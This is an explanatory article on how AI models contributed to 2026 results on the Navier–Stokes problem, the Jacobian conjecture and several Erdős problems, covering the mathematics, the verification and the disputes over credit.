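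The two constructions also have similarities. In both, a large flow amplifies small waves exponentially, and both use an outside force, which was an unusual way to attack the problem. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may well have read the pair's papers. The general direction of OpenAI's proof could therefore have come from those papers, even if its central mechanism came from elsewhere.

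### How the agents found it

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, plus some easier problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

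Many copies of the model, called agents, worked in groups and could run code and exchange messages within their group. Some groups received statements A and B and others received C and D, so together the prompts covered every version of the problem. The first breakthrough came on one of the easier problems, when nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup of the Euler equations with no outside force.

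OpenAI's staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and completed the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

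The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments language models write in), or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, more than the prize is worth.

People therefore managed the search closely. They chose the problems, noticed which line of work was succeeding and decided where to put the computing power. OpenAI does not report that anyone supplied a mathematical idea, and it says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If that account is accurate, Clark was right to credit the agents with core insights here. It is less clear whether they would have concentrated on the right problem without human direction.

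Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. In a statement published in The Pioneer, he said that he had received no answer about training and was making no accusation. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The company pointed out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, needs no force. The difference in mechanism is the best reason to doubt that the drafts supplied the main idea, though they could have helped the model in less visible ways.

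### Checking and reactions

GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, translated it into Lean in another 17 hours. The proof passed Lean's check, so people only had to confirm that the Lean statement matches Fefferman's. Understanding the 166-page proof takes longer. A two-part work has since covered the same material. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) deals with the vortex and cites OpenAI's sections on it in particular. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) deals with the pulses.

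The answer did not surprise specialists. On the night of Alpöge and Buckmaster's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that mathematicians now widely expected a blowup to be possible with a smooth force, and even without a force. According to *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque, many specialists in such equations had said over the years that a blowup was the right way to bet. But "ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", Córdoba told Quanta Magazine. Nobody had a construction that worked until the agents supplied one.

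Quanta Magazine wrote that the result, if it held up, would be by a significant margin the most important proof an AI had found so far. Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Martínez-Zoroa was happy for Buckmaster but added that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

Others objected to the version of the problem that OpenAI had solved. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September), Howlett described the use of a force as a controversial loophole, though one that seemed to leave the proof eligible for the prize. Fefferman's description plainly allows a force, so OpenAI solved the official problem. But the objection has some merit, because many mathematicians most wanted to know whether a fluid can reach a singularity without a force, and in September that was still open.

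### The result without a force

Buckmaster and Alpöge answered that question on 20 November by proving that a smooth flow with no outside force can reach a singularity in finite time, both in unbounded space and in a periodic box. This disproves statements A and B and gives another proof of C and D, with the force set to zero.

Their method is quite different from OpenAI's. Tao (2026) described the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the expected paths to the result. A computer first finds an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning that the same pattern repeats, each time smaller and faster by a fixed factor, so infinitely many repetitions fit into a finite time. The mathematicians then prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

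A simpler case shows how an approximate calculation can prove something exact. The square of 1.4 is 1.96 and the square of 1.5 is 2.25, so some number between 1.4 and 1.5 has a square of exactly 2, even though nobody has written out all its digits. For a fluid, the proof has to show that the approximate flow satisfies the equations closely enough and that small errors do not grow too large. The computer stores each number as a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

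The paper has 79 pages, and its Lean version runs to about 600,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. The Lean proof assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists. The evidence for that assumption is a separate file of numbers, called a certificate, and a calculation that checks it. On 21 November neither was public, so outsiders could check the reasoning from the profile to the blowup, but not the evidence for the profile itself. The authors had released only a cryptographic hash of the certificate, which would let others confirm later that the file had not changed, and said they would publish the file soon.

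The authors used Anthropic's Claude models throughout. Buckmaster wrote that after the events of September they "couldn't risk waiting", and he described the text as unpolished and heavily machine-assisted. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work before it was a properly written proof. He found a companion paper easier to take in. In that paper, which was written for human readers and checked in Lean, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu prove that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without a force.

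The November result matters more for the study of fluids, but it is weaker evidence of machine creativity. Two specialists led the work and followed a route that others in the field already expected to succeed. AI let them complete an enormous calculation and proof in a short time. The agents in September had no such route to follow for their central mechanism, as far as the published record shows.

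### The prize

OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Faisal reports that the Clay Institute's rules require a solution to be published and then generally accepted for two years. An award for either proof is therefore unlikely before late 2028. By then the institute may have to decide how to divide the credit among OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge, and the two Spanish mathematicians whose work came first.

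## The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 is false in three or more dimensions. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 19 July 2026, four months before his Navier–Stokes result with Buckmaster. He found the counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It consists of three short polynomials, and a reader can check most of it by hand. The two-dimensional case is still open.

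### The statement

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). If u = x + y² and v = y, then x = u − v² and y = v, so the inverse of F is (u − v², v), which is also a polynomial map and sends (5, 2) back to (1, 2).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. To calculate it, one writes down how fast each output changes with each input. For F, the first output changes at rate 1 with x and 2y with y, and the second at rate 0 with x and 1 with y:

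| | Rate with x | Rate with y |
|---|---|---|
| x + y² | 1 | 2y |
| y | 0 | 1 |

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Here the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1, so F bends the plane but leaves every area unchanged.

Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse must have a constant Jacobian determinant. The inverse cancels the stretching at every point, so the two determinants multiply to 1, and two polynomials can do that only if both are constants. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked about the converse. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The numbers may be complex, meaning they can include square roots of negative numbers.

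A nonzero determinant guarantees that a map is invertible locally, so inputs close to each other have different outputs. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes the conjecture as the assertion that such a map is also invertible globally. It would fail if a map always gave neighbouring points different outputs but gave two distant points the same output.

Maps that are not polynomials can easily do this. The map (eˣ, y·e⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere, but eˣ repeats each time x increases by 2πi, so (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) both go to (1, 0). Nonconstant polynomials never repeat in this way, so mathematicians had some reason to hope the conjecture was true.

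### What mathematicians knew before 2026

The Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the problem in 1884, before Keller's paper, and published a flawed proof at the same time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant rate of change is a straight line. Stuart Wang proved it in 1980 for polynomials of degree two in any number of variables. Two years later Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that proving it for degree three would prove it for every degree, because any counterexample can be converted into one of degree three. The conversion adds variables, however, so a high-degree counterexample in few variables becomes a degree-three counterexample in many.

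Attempted proofs kept failing. The condition on the determinant is a set of equations about how the map behaves near each point, and a proof had to derive from it a statement about points far apart. By 2004 journals had published at least five incorrect proofs of the two-dimensional case. That year the algebraist Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved it, and said he had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail, but the two-dimensional case remains open. *Infinite-dimensional algebraic varieties and proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*, from 1999, gave a detailed proof for every dimension, but the counterexample now shows that the proof is wrong.

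According to 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, Yitang Zhang worked on the Jacobian conjecture for his doctorate and relied on a lemma that turned out to be false, which contributed to his long struggle to find an academic job. He later became famous for a theorem about gaps between prime numbers.

Several specialists had come to suspect that the conjecture was true in two dimensions and false in general. Arno van den Essen raised the possibility in 1997, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh in 1998 and Edward Formanek in 2011. The 2026 answer agreed with their guess, but none of them had a counterexample.

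### The counterexample

Alpöge made the announcement in a post on X that began "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". He thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the problem, and his "other close friend fable" for working during the football World Cup final. Claude Fable 5 had been out for less than six weeks. The post gave this map from three-dimensional space to itself:

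First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map needs a constant determinant and two inputs with the same output. Three inputs have the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Each sum in the table lists its terms in the same order as above.

| Input (x, y, z) | First output | Second output | Third output |
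|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The determinant is −2 everywhere. At (0, 0, 0), the first output changes only with z, at rate 1, the second only with y, at rate 1, and the third only with x, at rate 2. The product of these rates is 2, and the reversed order of the variables makes the determinant negative. At other points the calculation is longer, but a computer algebra program can expand the determinant and show that every term containing x, y or z cancels.

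In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, to confirm that the map is a counterexample. Their entry is dated 20 July, and others posted Lean checks the same day.

The same map refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the map by adding variables and leaving them unchanged.

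### Why the map works

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counts 360 adjustable coefficients in a general map of degree seven in three variables. The map's Jacobian determinant can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and the coefficients of all of them must be zero. These equations outnumber the unknowns but still have solutions, since every invertible polynomial map satisfies them. A counterexample has to be a solution that is not invertible. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force.

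In the rest of the post, on his blog What's new, Tao explained why the cancellation happens. The cubic s²t − t³/4 factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Any of the three factors can serve as the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic polynomial therefore multiply to the same cubic.

Alpöge's map is this multiplication written in coordinates. Each input (x, y, z) represents a pair whose linear polynomial is xs + (1 + xy)t, and each output (p, q, r) represents the cubic (r/2)s³ + s²t + (q/2)st² + pt³. The shared output (−1/4, 0, 0) represents s²t − t³/4. For the three inputs in the table, the linear polynomials are t, s − t/2 and −s − t/2, the three factors of that cubic, apart from a sign.

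The multiplication is still invertible locally. A small change to a cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can tell which root belonged to the linear polynomial, provided that the quadratic does not share it. Tao ensured this by requiring the resultant of the two polynomials, which is zero when they share a root, to equal 1. The same condition rules out doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic, which would give another pair with the same product.

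A linear polynomial and a quadratic have five coefficients between them. The condition on the resultant removes one degree of freedom, and fixing the coefficient of s²t at 1 removes another. This leaves a curved three-dimensional set inside five-dimensional space, but the conjecture concerns maps that start from ordinary flat space. This set can be flattened using polynomials in both directions, though most sets of this kind cannot. Tao proved this by calculation and wrote that he did not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

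The explanation also came partly from AI. Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, had posted a geometric version the day after the announcement and credited it to GPT. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot while writing his post.

A further explanation followed on 23 July. According to Gao (2026), *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Speyer showed that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. A point off the curve can lie on several of these tangents, so the sweep can reach it several times. Gao extended this idea to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two, including ones in which arbitrarily many inputs share a typical output.

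### Where the idea came from

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published an account of how Claude found the map. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found it, beyond his use of AI. Van den Essen set out to see how a person could have reached the same map with elementary mathematics.

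Van den Essen began with the third output. If any output of a map is a product of two non-constant polynomials, the map has no polynomial inverse. The simplest suitable polynomial is x + x²y, which factors as x(1 + xy) and whose rates of change are never all zero at the same point. It can't produce a counterexample in two dimensions, because Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that the two-dimensional conjecture holds whenever either output has prime degree, and this one has degree three. Van den Essen therefore added a third variable and tried x + x²y + x³z.

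He then assumed that the other two outputs contain z only to the first power. This makes the determinant a quadratic in z, with coefficients that depend on x and y. He set the z² coefficient to zero, then the z coefficient, and then required the remaining term to be constant, taking the simplest option wherever he had a choice. This left one unknown number λ, which had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The only solution is −2/3, and the resulting map is Alpöge's with the coordinates rescaled.

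The reconstruction needs little beyond calculus and patience, so a specialist could have found the map decades ago. But van den Essen already had the answer and was working backwards from it. He chose his third output after a former student's remark about Alpöge's factors, and he admitted that at first glance he had thought it too much to hope that x + x²y could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample. Someone without the answer might have given up at that point.

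The reduction to degree three may also have led people away from the answer. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) refers to a degree-three counterexample in twelve variables. Anyone who followed the standard advice and looked only at degree three would have been searching for a much larger map than Alpöge's.

*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a post on the forum Hacker News, makes the same point. Its author, who is not a mathematician, got Claude to find a counterexample again by giving it hints to ignore the standard reductions, search in three dimensions and look for a map that sends three inputs to each typical output. Three is the smallest possible number of inputs because Andrew Campbell's 1973 theorem rules out two. The experiment suggests that Claude can do the algebra once someone has narrowed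 the search. It can't show how Claude narrowed the search in July, since the author wrote the hints after the answer was public, and Anthropic does not let users see the model's full reasoning.

One group of algebraists thinks the idea may have been partly theirs. Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu had been writing a long paper on locally invertible polynomial maps. The finished version, *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (Vasiu, 2026), deals largely with number systems in which adding 1 to itself a prime number of times gives zero, and it disproves a variant of the conjecture for those systems. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted a statement in which Vasiu says that a draft went online in January 2025 without his knowledge, and that he understood it had later become "a feed of the AI models".

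Claude could have learned from the draft, which was public for a year and a half before the announcement, but there is little evidence that it did. Vasiu pointed to similarities between the draft and a seven-page AI-written paper on the website Ulam.ai, but that paper appeared on 20 July, after Alpöge's post, so it is weak evidence of how Claude found the map. Vasiu also received a 37-page comparison of the two texts, but an AI system wrote it after someone asked how they were related, and AI systems usually find some relation when asked that question. Alpöge said in September that if the draft did offer a plausible route to the result, its authors deserved credit as well.

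An older precedent dates from 1999, when Anatoli Vitushkin published a two-dimensional map with a constant determinant that sends two inputs to each typical output. It resembles factoring a quadratic, much as Alpöge's map resembles factoring a cubic. Vitushkin's map involves division, so it was not a counterexample, but it shows that part of the mechanism was already in the literature.

### What else fell, and what is still open

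The counterexample also disproved related conjectures. Jacques Dixmier's conjecture of 1968 concerns algebras built from variables and the operation of taking rates of change. It states that any transformation of such an algebra into itself that respects its rules can be undone. Earlier work had shown that if this held for n variables, the Jacobian conjecture would hold in n dimensions, so Dixmier's conjecture is false for three or more variables. The Poisson conjecture fails in the same cases. 李 reports that Alpöge said on X that he had announced the Jacobian result first because it was better known.

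AI systems soon found more counterexamples. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) disproves a statement about averages of polynomials in normally distributed random variables. That statement implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false too. The paper's author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and asked whether this one might have a small counterexample. The model produced one with four variables without further help. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found one with three. Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, reported that tens of follow-up papers to the Jacobian result appeared within a week, many written with AI.

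The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. Moh showed in 1983 that any two-dimensional counterexample must have a degree above 100, and later work raised the bound slightly. Stepan Orevkov proved in 1987 that a two-dimensional polynomial map with three inputs for each typical output cannot have a constant determinant, so Alpöge's mechanism has no direct two-dimensional version. The specialists who thought the conjecture was true in two dimensions and false in higher dimensions may still be right.

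### Whether a short answer can be creative

Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, said in July that the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest conjecture that AI had so far played a significant role in settling. But the importance of a question doesn't show how inventive its answer was, and the brevity of this answer can make it seem either more or less inventive than it was.

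Problems with short answers that are quick to check suit a machine. Claude could test a candidate in moments, so it could be wrong thousands of times and keep trying. In van den Essen's reconstruction, such a search might pick a form for the polynomials, solve for the coefficients and, if that failed, try another form. Little of this requires insight if the searcher is fast and persistent.

On the other hand, almost every form fails, and a searcher has to choose one in which 1,329 terms can cancel. Specialists who wanted a counterexample had failed for decades to find such a form, although they could have done the algebra. Van den Essen's first reaction to x + x²y is good evidence that the result was creative, if a creative result is one that needed an idea specialists lacked or did not expect to work.

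That standard applies to the result, not to how Claude reached it. Claude may have noticed that factoring a cubic is invertible locally but not globally and built the map from there, or it may have tried forms until one worked, with Jiang, Tao and Speyer discovering the geometry afterwards. Both routes lead to the same three polynomials, but a record of the original run would show which one Claude took.

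## The Erdős problems

In Bangkok, Clark mentioned "several" Erdős problems but did not name them. The most famous one that AI had solved by then was the unit distance problem, a 1946 question about points in a plane. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjectured answer, using ideas from a distant part of mathematics. AI tools had also helped settle many lesser-known Erdős problems since autumn 2025, mostly by finding a forgotten paper that contained the answer or by applying a standard method.

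### Erdős and the collection of his problems

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years, staying with one friend after another. He wrote more than 1,000 papers and posed thousands of questions, many in number theory and combinatorics, the study of how finite sets of objects can be arranged and counted. He promised cash prizes for some of the questions, ranging from $10 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard or important he thought they were.

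His questions were scattered across papers and letters until early 2023, when Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website. He wanted to keep track of which ones people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He worked out the most sensible version of each unclear question. In August 2025 he added a comments section, where amateurs and professionals began working together. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

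The collection suited AI because most of the problems belong to areas where language models do comparatively well, and their difficulty varies so much that even a weak system might solve a few. Companies also saw that a single public list of open problems could serve as a benchmark. But "open" on the site could simply mean that Bloom had not come across a solution.

### Forgotten solutions and standard methods

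That ambiguity soon embarrassed OpenAI. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it pointed him to a paper with the answer. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, Scientific American reported.

In October, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that he didn't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Weil deleted the post. The searches were useful because they saved people from working on questions that someone had already answered, but they were not evidence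 that GPT-5 could answer an open question.

Others made the same mistake. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price spent December 2025 giving batches of the problems to language models. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first that an AI had found entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977.

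By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic. The model had made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make a problem sound easier than it was. Tao wrote that AI had solved 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, but added that people had found similar results with similar proofs.

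### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit, which has three such pairs. Four points can have five, if they form two of these triangles sharing a side. They cannot have six, because no fourth point in the plane is one unit from all three corners of such a triangle.

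A 3 by 3 grid with unit spacing has 12 pairs of points one unit apart, six horizontal and six vertical. Nine points can form 18 such pairs if they are arranged as three copies of a unit equilateral triangle, one at each corner of a second unit triangle that is turned slightly relative to the first. The three copies contain nine pairs, and their matching corners form three more triangles, which add another nine. This arrangement has unit steps in six directions, compared with two in the grid.

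A large grid of n points has about 2n pairs at distance 1, but Erdős noticed that some other distances occur more often. A point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 and 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanting steps as well as the four straight ones. That makes about 6n pairs at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these unit distances. At distance √32,045, such a point has 64 neighbours, because 32,045 = 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 and each of these primes doubles the number of neighbours.

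Longer distances need larger grids, so the gain comes slowly. Erdős's construction gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent k above 1, such as 1.001, the largest possible number of pairs is below n^k once n is large enough.

Nobody could prove this. Erdős showed that the number is at most a constant times n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, where it remains. For a million points, ignoring constants, that reduced the limit from a billion pairs to a hundred million, still far more than any grid gives.

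On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the conjecture was false. Its model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many values of n for which n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs. The original proof gave no value for δ. Will Sawin of Princeton then refined the argument to reach an exponent of 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). With that exponent, multiplying the number of points by 10^100 raises the guaranteed number of pairs per point by a factor of only about 26. The true exponent could still be anywhere from 1.014114 to 4/3.

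### How the counterexample works

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The explanation here follows that version.

The proof treats each point of the plane as a complex number a + bi, where a is its horizontal position and b its vertical one. The numbers for which a and b are both whole are the Gaussian integers, and they form Erdős's grid. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so an arrangement with many such pairs needs many complex numbers of absolute value 1 to serve as steps between points.

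These steps of length 1 come from primes. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are mirror images with the same absolute value, so dividing the first by the second gives a number of absolute value 1, (3 + 4i)/5. This is the step of three across and four up in the shrunken grid. Erdős kept the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the steps become fractions with larger denominators, and the grid must have many more points to contain them.

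The AI's proof keeps a fixed set of primes and changes the number system. It uses algebraic number theory, the study of number fields, which are made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, meaning that each of its numbers takes two ordinary fractions to describe. In a suitable field of degree 2f, the prime 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors, and each pair adds a choice. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with f, even with 101 as the only prime.

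The number of points also grows exponentially with f, so the number of pairs has to grow faster. Suppose each increase of f by one multiplied the points by 100 and the pairs by 110. There would be about n^1.02 pairs, and unlike Erdős's gain, the extra 0.02 in the exponent would not shrink as n grew.

To turn such a field into points in a plane, the proof represents each number as a list of f complex coordinates, so the field's integers form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. It then takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which is a point in the plane. In the fields it uses, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The unit steps are therefore short in every coordinate, and many of them lead from one point in the region to another.

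In these larger systems, the factors of 101 are often ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, rather than individual numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the quotient of two ideals comes from an actual number only if they are in the same class. The proof deals with this by counting. If there are far more combinations of factors than classes, some class must contain many combinations.

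The other obstacle is the discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's integers lie in the lattice and also limits how many classes there can be. If it grew too fast with the degree, it would cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already shown that there are infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, in which the discriminant grows only exponentially. In such a tower, high powers of the factors of 101 give enough combinations to outweigh the discriminant.

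Sawin had the idea of using a single prime. OpenAI's model had used many primes, each only once, which required more careful control of the tower. Before Sawin refined it further, the simplified proof gave an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, already enough to refute the conjecture.

### Why specialists had missed it

Nearly every ingredient was in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument with ideals, and others had used towers of fields to build codes and sphere packings. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

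Sawin explained why that step was hard to see. Anyone generalising Erdős's grid would first try a larger but fixed field, and every fixed field gives the same bound as the Gaussian integers, so nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman, a specialist at the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also thought of increasing the degree, which was the central idea, but set it aside, calling it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. Most others were not looking for a counterexample, because Erdős had consistently said the conjecture was true.

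OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its search. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. People chose the collection, checked the result, and later improved the presentation with the help of Codex, but the mathematical idea came from the model.

OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning, which nobody has done for the Jacobian counterexample. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, said the model spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it had the crucial one. At one point it reasoned that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look."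 This looks much more like following a promising idea than testing formulas until one works.

The nine disagreed somewhat about how much this showed. Shankar thought current models could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Tim Gowers, of Cambridge and the Collège de France, would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that it contained a counterexample rather than a proof, which he thought would have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try fields of increasing degree with factors of limited size. He guessed the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the related question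 of how many different distances n points must have.

Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believed the group of experts who studied the AI's proof would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent that time looking for it. But without the proof, they would have had no reason to meet. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* likewise credits the AI with supposing Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

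A second AI system later reached the same central structure. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, found it after 15 rounds of exploration and wrote a 22-page draft. The researchers picked the problem after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that a counterexample existed. Even so, the run suggests that more than one model could find the idea.

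Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon also used the technique to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is that any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. They found sets that produce fewer of both than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers remains open.

### The problems Astra solved

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August included solutions to three more Erdős problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183. Problem 183 is about how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough. Astra proved that the number required grows faster than exponentially with k.

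OpenAI chose which results to announce. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried "other major problems without success". Nobody can work out how often Astra succeeds without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom therefore fixed the list of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems that he considered especially hard and interesting. Three of the conjectures are rival answers to the same question. Five models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no human guidance and no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

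A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets.

One of those three was problem 1, which Erdős traced to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. With n numbers there are 2ⁿ selections, so the largest number, N, has to grow quickly. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling from 1 gives a fraction of one half, and the best earlier construction had lowered this to about 0.22.

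Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false. It used linear algebra to build larger and larger matrices with determinants approaching zero, then converted them into sets of whole numbers. The proof does not show how large n must be for a given fraction. Bloom later found it more natural to think of the argument in terms of lattices. Astra succeeded in two of four attempts, costing $405 and $1,384, and the two proofs seem essentially the same.

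Problem 74 concerns networks of points and lines. A network is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi considered infinite networks in which every part with n points can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) lines. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew.

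Astra showed that three colours suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough. A network that isn't bipartite must contain a loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. The proof removes a few lines at a time to eliminate longer and longer odd loops, until two colours are enough. It then puts the lines back in stages, recolouring as it goes and controlling where the third colour appears.

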